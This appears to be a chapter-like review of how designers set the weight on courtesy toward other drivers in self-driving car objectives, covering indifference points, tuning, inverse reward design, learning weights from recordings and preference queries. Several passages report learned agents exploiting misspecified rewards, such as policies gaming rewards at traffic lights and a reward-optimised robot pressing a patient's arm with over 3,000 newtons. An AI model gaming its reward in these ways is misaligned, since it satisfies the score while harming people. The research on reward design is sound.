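An objective can pass the preference check and still be unsafe because its crash penalty is far too small. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 points per crash and scores 0 if it stays parked. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres earns 100 points and loses 100, so it scores the same as a parked car. This crash rate is the objective's *indifference point*. If the car crashed even slightly less often, driving would score higher than staying parked.

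Knox and colleagues calculate the point from three outcomes: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. They look for the probability of success, p, that satisfies

score of default = p × score of success + (1 − p) × score of failure

On a 10-kilometre trip, success scores 10 and a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. If p is the probability of success, the expected score is 10p − 95(1 − p), which equals 0 when p is 95/105, or 9.5 completed trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the failed one adds 5, which again makes 100 kilometres per crash.

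The two objectives that passed the preference check had indifference points of 1.02 and 0.11 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues compared these with police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014–15. By their estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be acceptable under even the stricter objective. This implies about 2,000 kilometres per crash for the drunk teenagers and something like 75,000 for sober ones, since the researchers assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. The penalty in the worked example would have to rise from 100 to about 75,000 to match the sober teenagers' crash rate.

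These comparisons are rough for two reasons, though neither comes close to explaining a gap this large. Police records miss many minor crashes, so people crash more often than the figures show. The two objectives also came from tests on short drives, about 40 metres through a crowd and about 20 metres across a junction, where a crash is likelier per kilometre than on an open road.

The score for staying parked also matters. In the stricter of the two objectives, the car lost points for every moment it spent on the task, so standing still for the full two minutes scored −120, while a completed drive scored about −31. The larger the penalty for standing still, the more often the car can crash and still score better by driving than by staying parked.

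One argument for a low crash penalty is that a learning system drives badly at first, so a high penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a reasonably good driver, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. Difficulty in training is therefore a poor reason to keep the penalty low in the finished objective.

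Indifference points are especially useful for courtesy because λ is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the objective adds 1 for each second the car is delayed and λ for each km/h of speed that the driver behind loses. If λ is 2, slowing her by 5 km/h is as bad as a ten-second wait. In the Waymo recordings described earlier, the driver behind typically lost 1.4 km/h when one person cut in ahead of another. The car would wait up to 2.8 seconds to avoid slowing her by that much, and someone who has never seen a cost function can judge whether that is reasonable.

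### Putting a price on someone's delay

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would give the designer ready-made exchange rates between terms. The objective would be the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects, with prices based on what people would pay for each outcome. Knox and colleagues did not know of anyone who had used such an objective for driving.

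To apply this to courtesy, suppose that an hour of anyone's time is worth $20, an invented figure. Making either another driver or the passenger three seconds late then costs 1.7 cents. Knox and colleagues say that terms in the same unit can be added without weights. But doing so in effect sets λ to 1, because it counts a dollar lost by a stranger as much as a dollar lost by the passenger. A designer who thinks that the car should favour its passenger, or favour others over its passenger, still has to multiply one side by a weight.

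The prices also raise questions of fairness. Rich people will generally pay more to avoid a delay, so prices based on willingness to pay would make the car give way more readily to expensive cars. Using one price for everybody avoids this. The designer must also decide whether a bus with 30 people counts 30 times, and whether three seconds lost by each of 1,200 drivers is as bad as an hour lost by one. There is no market price for being frightened by a close merge, so someone would have to estimate one, probably from a survey.

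Pricing makes the trade-offs visible. At the official US figure of $11.6 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone costs $11.60. If delay is priced at $20 an hour, this equals about 35 minutes, so a system with this objective would take that risk to save 36 minutes. A designer who finds this unacceptable can raise the price of a death or put a hard limit on risk. An objective without prices may contain the same trade, but nobody is likely to notice it.

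### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams in Knox and colleagues' review described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until they were satisfied with the driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues found the same practice outside driving in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), where 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

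Weights set by hand may suit only one piece of software. If a planner underestimates how much other drivers will brake, a designer may raise λ until the merges look polite. When someone later corrects the predictions, the same λ makes the car too cautious.

Booth and colleagues measured how serious this can be in a small simulated grid world, where an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 sets of these rewards and ranked the sets by the true score. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the sets again.

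The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. With one set of rewards, the average total was between 5,000 and 20,000 when the algorithm gave future rewards nearly full weight, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it discounted them more heavily.

The researchers also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design rewards for the same task. Of these, 53% submitted rewards that encouraged the wrong behaviour in some layouts of the grid. Among the 22 people who had tried several sets of rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had tried and abandoned a set that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

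The behaviour went wrong mainly because people scored each situation by how good it seemed at that moment and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative rewards for the other two situations. The best strategy under those rewards was to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step.

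A courtesy term can favour the wrong behaviour even when each penalty looks sensible. Suppose a planner adds a penalty every tenth of a second, with 8 for making another driver brake hard and 1 for slowing her slightly. One second of hard braking adds 80 and ten seconds of slight slowing adds 100, so the planner favours making her brake hard. The designer can catch this by adding up the penalties over the whole manoeuvre.

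These experiments used one toy problem and agents that learn, so the percentages don't carry over to a planner that calculates its route. But a planner has its own settings, such as how far ahead it looks. If it looks only one second ahead, it misses any braking it causes after three seconds. Looking further ahead could make the car more courteous at the same λ, so a designer who changes the planner should check λ again.

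Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The first is designing temporary hints that help a system learn. The second is when watching the car teaches the designer something about good driving, for example that cyclists are bothered by passes that drivers would not mind. In the second case the designer is correcting the objective, whereas raising λ to hide a fault in the planner leaves the fault in place.

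### Treating the chosen weight as evidence

Even careful tuning covers only the situations the designer thought to test. In the merge example, a λ of 1 and a λ of 2 give the same result in light traffic but not in heavy traffic. A designer who picked 1 after testing only in light traffic has not really decided how the car should merge in heavy traffic, but it will cut in there.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the weights it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method considers many possible sets of intended weights, w*. For each one, it estimates how likely a designer with those intentions would have been to write down the actual weights, w:

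P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β · V)

V measures how well a robot following w would behave in the tested situations, judged by w*. The number β reflects the designer's assumed skill at choosing weights. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then turns these figures into a probability for each w*. Two sets of weights that would have produced the same behaviour in the tests are about equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

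The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer's weights covered only those two terrains, but the new maps also contained lava, so a robot that took the weights literally had no incentive to avoid it. A second robot drew a sample of plausible weights and chose the route with the best worst-case score, and it entered lava much less often. Both did worse when they first had to classify each square, because they sometimes mistook lava for the target.

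In the heavy-traffic merge, every λ from 0.5 to 2.5 fits the designer's tests. The worst-case penalty for cutting in is 2 + 6 × 2.5 = 17, and the penalty for waiting is always 9, so a cautious planner waits. Planning for the worst case is a sensible default, but it is biased toward waiting, because the penalty for waiting doesn't depend on λ and uncertainty about λ therefore counts only against cutting in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and they expect it will need to ask its designer follow-up questions. They also generated the designer's weights by computer, so their experiment did not test how well the method handles the mistakes people make.

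Booth and colleagues provide some of that missing evidence. Of their 30 participants, 25 wrote rewards that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that also worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. This matches the assumption in inverse reward design that the weights are reliable only for the cases the designer had in mind.

Two follow-up methods help designers cover more cases. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer tunes a separate set of weights for each situation, and the software combines them into an estimate of the underlying objective. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead searches for the situations most likely to expose a bad set of weights. With a simulated designer, it led to better weights than testing random situations or the ones that looked most difficult. In one revealing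 scene, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A designer who tests λ only in dense traffic could miss such faults.

### Starting cautious and loosening

Designers of side-effect penalties also have to choose a λ, and have studied what happens as it changes. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which the researchers generated at random. The agent compares its prospects after acting with its prospects after doing nothing, and maximises

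reward − λ × (change in ability ÷ total ability)

The researchers tried this method, *attainable utility preservation*, in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The agent began to cause damage when λ was small, and when λ was above 1 it never reached the goal in any world that had one. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but also ended the episode, leaving the agent unable to pursue anything else. The change in its ability therefore equaled the total, so reaching the goal scored 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this was less than the 0 it scored for doing nothing.

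Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. If the designer stops too early, the agent does too little instead of causing harm.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested final values for λ of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 in SafeLife, a much larger game in which the agent can destroy patterns of living cells. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as one with no penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. It became more cautious at 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. A designer who tried only 1 and 5 might have concluded that the penalty was useless, so it makes sense to lower λ by large factors first and in smaller steps later.

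The direction of the search for a courtesy weight affects who bears the consequences of whatever the tests miss. It is the passenger if the designer starts high and other drivers if the designer starts low. Suppose one designer starts the merge example at a λ of 3, where the car waits, and lowers it until the car takes the wide gap at 2.4. Another starts at 0 and raises λ until the car stops cutting in, at 0.6. In light traffic, both cars merge the same way. In heavy traffic, the first car waits and the second cuts in close.

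This is a good reason to start high, but only if doing nothing is reasonably safe. A car that stops on a motorway endangers the people behind it. The designer should first check that the car moves when λ is 0, because if it doesn't, lowering λ won't help. Different manoeuvres also become possible at different values. If the car merges at 2.4 but won't turn left across traffic until λ drops to 1.5, the designer has to decide whether being able to make the turn is worth pushier merges.

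Software can also adjust the penalty weight while the system is running. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises the weight after each bad outcome and lowers it slightly after each good one, until bad outcomes occur no more often than a target rate, which a person has to choose.

### Letting software search for the weights

*Bayesian optimisation* automates the search. The software tries one set of weights, records the score, and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of sets it hasn't tried. It uses the model to pick the next set, so it needs far fewer trials than a search through every combination.

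In *PRISM*, Dan, Hurova and colleagues (2026) used this method for a two-armed robot that carries balls, trays and boxes through clutter. They tested each set of weights on complete tasks from random starting positions, and the tuning raised the success rate on all four tasks. Because the tuning took place before the robot started work, it did not slow the robot's planning. The user still had to choose the terms in the cost function.

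The search also needs a score. For a robot carrying a tray, the score can be whether the tray arrives, but courtesy has no such obvious measure. If the score counts only how quickly the car completes its trips, the search will tend to push λ towards zero, because other drivers will brake. If the score is instead the car's own cost plus m times the inconvenience to others, then with a perfect planner, setting λ equal to m always gives the best possible score. The designer learns nothing new from that search, having already chosen the exchange rate when choosing m.

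A search is more useful when the planner is imperfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best weights for a limited agent may differ from those its designer uses to judge the results. For example, if a planner predicts only half of the inconvenience it causes, a λ of 2m would compensate. A search that scores real outcomes can find that value, although fixing the prediction would be better. It helps to write down m separately from λ, because m is how much other people should count, while λ is whatever weight makes a particular planner behave accordingly.

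Language models can now write, test and revise the whole reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the results as typically far better than rewards written by people, but also reports high-scoring behavior with faults that the score didn't measure. In one task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the available reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural.

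The two raters agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Two people are too few to establish much, but judging whether a merge was considerate seems closer to judging naturalness than task completion, so one person's ratings would be a weak basis for a courtesy score.

### Training first and choosing later

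A developer can also postpone the choice by training one policy to drive under many different weights. Xiong and colleagues have each simulated car draw its own weights, an idea they took from GigaFlow, the system behind *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). *TerraZero* (2026) uses the same approach and also switches off some terms for some cars. After training, an operator can set the weights with a slider or a spoken request. Knox and colleagues see an advantage where the right weights change over time, as the weight on fuel does when fuel prices rise.

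Making a policy adjustable can make it drive worse. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy trained with varying weights on reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road had a goal score of 94.70%, compared with 99.29% for a similar policy trained without them. This loss may be avoidable, since another adjustable policy in the same experiments, which received a signal about its role instead of a set of weights, scored 99.41%.

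Adjustable weights also do not fix a badly designed term. Sisask and colleagues confirmed that changing the weights produced the variety of driving styles they intended, but their policies also learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights, a loophole of the kind covered by Knox and colleagues' fourth check.

A developer who wants to set λ after training has to include a courtesy term from the start, with a baseline and a range of λ values. If the range stops at 1, nobody knows how the car will drive at 3. Within the range, the developer can compare drives and calculate indifference points at several values without retraining the policy, so the checks take much less computation.

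## Learning the weight from how people drive

A designer can try to estimate λ from recorded traffic, instead of choosing it, by using inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh and colleagues used this method to obtain a driver's cost function.

### From recorded merges to a weight

The researcher first lists the terms of the driver's cost, called *features*, such as jerk or closeness to other cars. The cost is a weighted sum of these features, as in a planner's objective, but the weights are unknown.

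The method also needs an assumption about how cost affects behaviour. People don't always pick the cheapest trajectory, so the usual version, *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, makes cheaper trajectories exponentially more likely:

P(trajectory) = exp(−C) ÷ (the sum of exp(−C) over every possible trajectory)

Adding 1 to a trajectory's cost makes it about 2.7 times less likely. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most likely.

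For example, suppose ten drivers face the earlier merge. One cuts in, which has an own cost of 2 and inconveniences the other driver by 6. Eight leave a wide gap (own cost 4, inconvenience 2), and one waits (own cost 9, inconvenience 0).

| λ | Cut in close | Wide gap | Wait | Probability of the ten choices, relative to the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| 1.1 | 8% | 87% | 5% | 100% |
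| 2 | 0.2% | 73% | 27% | 3% |

The best fit is a λ of about 1.1, where the model's predicted average inconvenience equals the recorded average of 2.2. If all ten drivers had waited, no finite λ would fit best, because raising λ always makes waiting more likely. Researchers can keep the estimate finite by penalizing large weights.

Real drivers choose from a continuous range of trajectories, so the sum in the formula becomes an integral that is usually too hard to calculate. Sun and colleagues approximated the integral by treating the cost around each recorded trajectory as a smooth bowl with that trajectory at the bottom. This assumes that no small change would have lowered the driver's cost, so the method can treat a small driving error as a preference.

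### The 2018 highway fit

Sun and colleagues applied the method to 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, which cameras on nearby buildings had filmed. They used 100 to fit the weights and kept 53 for testing. One fit included only the merging driver's own features. The other added a courtesy term for one other driver and treated the remaining vehicles as moving obstacles.

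| Weight on | Fit without courtesy | Fit with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 20,800 | 196 |
| Acceleration (measured as jerk) | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy (λ) | none | 98,900 |

The version with courtesy fitted the 100 training examples better, but any model would be expected to fit better with an extra adjustable weight. The other 53 examples are a more informative test. On those, trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues concluded that people are probably trying to be courteous too.

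The result is good evidence that merging drivers take account of the car behind, but weaker evidence of why they do. A driver who cares only about not being hit from behind would also leave a wide gap. The safety term depends only on distance, so it has the same value for a car closing in fast from behind as for one driving alongside at a steady speed, if both are at the same distance. The courtesy term includes the braking the merge would cause, so it may partly capture a danger to the merging driver that the safety term misses.

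### Why nobody should copy the number 98,900

The size of λ, like that of the weights on speed and safety, depends on the scales of the terms. A λ of 98,900 therefore does not mean that people care almost 100,000 times more about a stranger's convenience than about their own.

The size of λ also depends on which weight the researchers fix at 1. Dividing every weight in the column by 67,000 sets the weight on jerk to 1 and λ to about 1.5, without changing how the plans rank.

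Changing the list of features has a larger effect. When Sun and colleagues added courtesy and fitted the same recordings, the weight on speed fell by a factor of 106 and the weight on jerk rose by a factor of 116. The speed weight went from 36 times the jerk weight to less than 1/300 of it. This can happen when features vary together. For instance, a smooth merge tends to have little jerk and to save the driver behind from braking, so a fit can explain the same manoeuvre by putting weight on either feature.

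A weight λ fitted with one set of features has no meaning in a planner that uses another. An indifference point, such as how many seconds of delay the fitted drivers would accept to avoid slowing someone by 5 km/h, is easier to transfer. A designer could calculate this delay, then repeat the fit with different features and compare the results. If the delay stays near three seconds, it probably reflects something about the drivers, but if it jumps between one second and thirty, the recordings have not determined the trade-off.

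### Does a driver have one courtesy weight?

Sun and colleagues fitted one λ to all their drivers. Schwarting and colleagues instead estimated a separate social value orientation for each driver in 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic on US Highway 101. They first learned the drivers' reward functions from the recordings. To estimate an angle, they predicted a driver's trajectory under many possible angles and looked for the closest match with what the driver did. They then compared four ways of predicting the traffic:

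| Model of the drivers | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: each driver treats the others as obstacles keeping to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.95 |
| Best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.82 |
| Angle estimated moment by moment | 0.75 |

The error was 25% below the baseline when the angle changed during an interaction and 18% below when the best angle was held fixed throughout it. The best fixed angle could differ from one merge to the next, so a single angle for all the drivers would presumably have reduced the error by less than 18%.

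In one merge, for example, both drivers looked egoistic after two seconds, and the driver in the main lane left no room. By five seconds she had dropped back to open a gap, and her estimated angle had become more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, she closed the distance again and her angle returned to egoistic. Across the dataset, merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others.

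This counts against using one fixed weight to predict other people. It is less clear that a car needs a changing weight of its own, because a driver can change her behaviour while her preferences stay constant. Perhaps she dropped back at five seconds because giving way had become easier for her. If the model leaves that out, it will show up in the fitted weight as a change in how courteous she is.

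The case for giving different roles separate weights is better, though the evidence conflicts on which role is more courteous. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses the same courtesy term as Sun and colleagues, predicts that drivers with right of way will care less about courtesy. But the merging drivers on Highway 101, who normally have to fit in with traffic already in the lane, were the more competitive group.

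Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, studied 219 pairs of drivers at three roundabouts. They defined courtesy as leaving the other driver's likely behaviour close to what it would have been without the car. They then estimated how much of the time courtesy was a driver's main motive, as opposed to self-interest or a wish to make the other driver predictable:

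| Roundabout | Pairs | Courtesy among entering drivers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, stop signs | 168 | 49% |
| United States, yield signs | 25 | 31% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 14% |

At the roundabout with stop signs, the drivers already inside had right of way and scored 43%, only slightly less than those entering. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two countries to culture. However, each country's figure comes from about 25 pairs at one roundabout, so the layout or the traffic could also explain the difference. The effect of the stop signs may simply reflect the law, which requires entering drivers to stop. A stationary car disturbs nobody, so the method will count obeying the law as courtesy.

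An estimate that improves predictions may still not measure a preference. *SocialTraj* updates each driver's angle as the traffic moves and uses it to predict the next five seconds. On American highway recordings, its average position error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.31 when the researchers fixed every angle at 45°, 0.33 at 0° and 0.36 at 90°. The corresponding errors on German recordings were 0.24, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 metres.

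In the worked example from Interstate 80, however, the estimated angle of the driver who let another car in rose to about 135°, which the paper interprets as strong altruism. In the angle formula, 135° gives a driver's own reward a negative weight, which would mean she preferred to be worse off. She had only been driving slowly, at about 7 metres per second. The merging driver's angle also rose towards 135° as that car sped up after the merge. The angle seems to summarise recent movement here, which is useful for prediction, but a designer who copied it into a car's objective would get a car that tries to delay itself.

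### Driving that contains no information about courtesy

If none of a driver's options would inconvenience anyone, the courtesy term is zero for all of them. Every λ then gives the same probabilities, and the recording provides no evidence about the weight. A lot of driving is like this, so a huge dataset may contain little evidence about courtesy.

Schwarting and colleagues saw the effect in a simulated merge where they knew the other driver's true angle, 80°. The estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain while the cars were far apart. It quickly settled near 80° once the merging car approached the end of its lane and the two cars had to interact, then drifted away again after the merge.

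Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, had this problem with recordings of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. Their model includes a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. This weight represents safety rather than courtesy, but it too matters only when drivers get in each other's way. In the recordings, crossing vehicles typically stayed 9 to 13 metres apart, while the conflict term becomes important at about 3 metres. Varying the weight from 10 to 1,000 changed the model's position error for the typical driver by no more than 6 centimetres.

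The same weight made a large difference in tighter encounters. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 conflicts in which two vehicles would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. The vehicles collided in 43% of them with the weight at 100 and in 12% with the weight at 1,000. The researchers therefore set this weight from safety targets and used the recordings only for the weights that the recordings could determine. A designer should check λ the same way before trusting a fitted value, by changing it tenfold and seeing whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

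Another remedy is to select recordings in which drivers compete for space. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) does this with German motorway data, using moments when a driver had both a reason to overtake and a tight gap to move into. Song modelled each moment as a game in which one driver chooses whether to cut in and the other whether to yield, and learned their rewards from the data. At best, 51% of the cut-ins a model predicted took place, and a model predicted 49% of all actual cut-ins. When a comparable model used rewards based on physics instead of data, only 4.4% of its predicted cut-ins took place.

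### Selfish and cooperative models of the same drivers

Even when drivers do interact, very different objectives can fit the same trajectories. Khakpour and colleagues fitted one model in which each driver minimises only their own cost while anticipating the others, and another in which all the drivers minimise their total cost. The first sets λ, the weight on the other drivers' whole costs, to 0 and the second sets it to 1. The researchers fitted the remaining weights separately for each model, so those weights could make up for the difference in λ. The selfish model reproduced the recorded positions with an average error of 1.00 metre, and the cooperative one with 1.05 metres.

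The models differed more clearly when they predicted drivers left out of the fitting, given only the starting position and route. The average error was 7.45 metres for the selfish model and 7.77 for the cooperative one. The gap widened to 0.42 metres among drivers with another vehicle close by. A designer should therefore judge a fitted λ by how well it predicts new drivers, as Sun and colleagues did with their 53 test cases.

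Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers are best described as pursuing their own objectives while anticipating each other. This does not necessarily contradict the courtesy that Sun and colleagues found, because Khakpour and colleagues compared only the two ends of the range, and a λ of 0.3 might have predicted better than either. In addition, 703 of the 819 vehicles were at junctions with traffic lights, which often determine who gives way.

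### What happened when a planner used fitted weights

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, used the method to build a working planner for two small powered vehicles, each carrying one person, meant to travel side by side so that the passengers could talk. Ten pairs of people drove the vehicles around an office corridor for a total of 409 minutes. For each sampled moment, the researchers generated a set of possible movements and identified the one closest to what the driver did next. They then fitted the weights that made those choices most likely.

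The fitted weights generalized to new people. Morales and Ferreri refitted the weights with one pair left out at a time. On average, the refitted weights ranked the movement that a driver in the left-out pair had chosen above about 90% of the alternatives. Using the weights in a planner was harder.

The drivers were nearly always cruising, but a planner also has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. Morales and Ferreri warn that a fit without low speeds leaves standing still "unpriced", meaning that the weights were never fitted to penalize it, so they took a quarter of their samples from moments when the vehicle was moving at less than 0.6 metres per second. A courtesy fit could have the same gap if the recordings contain only completed merges, because they would not directly show how long drivers will wait before giving up.

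Some of what looked like preference came from the equipment. The recorded speeds peaked at 1.24 metres per second because a limiter stopped the vehicles from going faster. Fitting a preferred speed to the data gave 1.09 metres per second, which the researchers replaced with the limiter's speed. Similarly, a driver stuck in a queue may look patient only because the traffic ahead prevents them from going faster.

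Averaging also produced a riding pattern that none of the pairs used. The pairs alternated every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and riding level, about 1.41 metres apart. The planner had a single preferred separation and settled at about 1.16 metres. Fitting one λ to a mixture of pushy and generous drivers could similarly produce a car that drives like neither group.

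Finally, the fit treated each moment separately, so it could not detect problems that build up over a journey, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning on the spot. Morales and Ferreri therefore changed several of the fitted weights. They set the weight on the partner's interests to 0.5 instead of learning it. This value counts both people equally and corresponds to a λ of 1.

In simulation, the finished planner kept the vehicles in a good position for conversation 81% of the time in one direction around an empty corridor and 92% in the other. The human drivers it learned from managed 53% and 56%. The planner did better partly because the researchers were willing to depart from what those drivers did.

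### From describing drivers to instructing a car

The best argument for giving a car a human λ is that people will find the car easier to predict. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars in California, in which human drivers rear-ended the car in 57% of cases, and say that many of these crashes happened because the car did something unexpected. By this argument, a car should be more competitive when it merges, because people are. But the same paper suggests that a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative car, so a designer may have to choose between merging as people do and merging prosocially.

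Weights learned from human driving also reflect the circumstances people drove in. Someone who cuts in on a congested highway may be late for work or may have misjudged the gap, and either would affect the fitted weights. The designer must also decide whom to copy. Even if larger studies confirmed the difference in courtesy between drivers at the American and German roundabouts, the designer would still have to decide whether a car in Germany ought to be less courteous than one in the United States.

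None of this matters when the planner uses the weights to predict other drivers, because the aim there is to describe them accurately. For the car's own λ, a fitted value works better as a reference point. If drivers on a certain road typically accept a three-second delay to avoid making someone brake, a designer who makes the car accept six seconds can say how far that departs from local habit and explain why. The designer can't get that reason from recordings, but could ask people how they want a car to behave, and they may prefer a style unlike their own.

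## Learning the weight by asking people to choose

In a *preference query*, a person sees two ways of driving and says which is better. People can often answer even if they have no idea what λ should be, and the researcher can pose situations that recordings seldom contain, such as a merge into a gap that is barely long enough. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied the method to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* because people find it hard to demonstrate or score an aggressive manoeuvre.

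### From an answer to a weight

People don't always choose the plan that suits them best, so the method assumes that they usually do and make more mistakes when two plans are close. The usual formula is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(C_A − C_B))

where C_A and C_B are the total costs of the two plans for a given λ. If the costs are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A costs 1 less, the probability is 73%, and if it costs 3 less, 95%. This is the assumption behind maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two plans instead of every possible one, so there is no difficult sum to approximate.

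Each answer then changes the probability of every candidate λ through Bayes' rule:

new probability of λ ∝ old probability × probability of the answer if λ is right

Suppose a designer thinks λ for the earlier merge is equally likely to be 0.25, 1 or 3. The designer first asks a person to choose between the wide gap (own cost 4, inconvenience 2) and cutting in (own cost 2, inconvenience 6), then between the wide gap and waiting (own cost 9, inconvenience 0). The person chooses the wide gap both times.

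| λ | At first | Chance of the first answer | After the first answer | Chance of the second answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The first answer makes a weight of 0.25 less likely, because a person with that weight would probably have cut in. The second makes 3 less likely. A λ of 1 is now the most likely, but 0.25 and 3 still have about a 20% chance each, because the formula allows for careless answers.

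How fast the probabilities move depends on the units of the costs. If an engineer divides every cost by ten, the plans rank as before, but the first answer now moves the probabilities only to 0.27, 0.31 and 0.42, because the formula treats smaller differences as harder to notice. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a multiplier on the costs that corrects for this by setting how erratic the person is assumed to be. A designer who leaves out the multiplier is assuming that it equals 1.

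### Picking the next question

Questions differ in how much they reveal, and people tire of answering them, so Sadigh and colleagues had the software design each question. It kept a large sample of plausible weights and searched for the pair of plans that would rule out the most of them whichever plan the person chose. Such a pair splits the plausible weights as evenly as possible. In tests with a simulated person whose true weights the researchers knew, the method got closer to those weights than asking random questions or picking questions from a ready-made list.

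Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in this rule. If the two plans are identical, the person has to guess, so the split is even and the question gets the best possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. They argue that the rule had worked only because the software usually failed to find the question with the best score. Even when the plans differ, they may be nearly impossible to tell apart. For a household robot that could move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the rule would have the person choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

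They proposed choosing the question with the highest *information gain* instead. This is the software's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. Subtracting the second part penalises questions that the person would find difficult. The table applies the rule to the merge before the person has answered anything. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

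| Question | Chance of the first option if λ is 0.25 | If λ is 1 | If λ is 3 | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in or wait | 99.6% | 73% | under 0.01% | 58% | 0.69 bits |
| Cut in or late merge | 96% | 43% | under 0.01% | 46% | 0.59 bits |
| Wide gap or wait | 99% | 95% | 27% | 74% | 0.43 bits |
| Cut in or wide gap | 73% | 12% | under 0.01% | 28% | 0.40 bits |
| Wide gap or late merge | 91% | 85% | 52% | 76% | 0.11 bits |
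| Two identical plans | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The designer in the worked example should have first asked the person to choose between cutting in and waiting. If the person prefers to wait, the probability that the weight is 0.25 falls to less than 1%. If the person prefers to cut in, a weight of 3 becomes practically impossible. The older rule would have asked the person to compare the identical plans or, failing that, cutting in and the late merge.

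People can also answer that two plans are "about equal", an option that Bıyık and colleagues added to their formula. In their simulations, this option reduced the number of wrong answers. With the setting they used, the probability that λ is 1 would rise to 98% if a person answered "about equal" to the question about cutting in and waiting. The two plans tie at a λ of about 1.17, so a person who can't decide between them has in effect said that their λ is near that value.

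Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people, 15 in two simulations (driving and throwing objects into baskets) and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, without knowing which was which. The participants found the questions based on information gain easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

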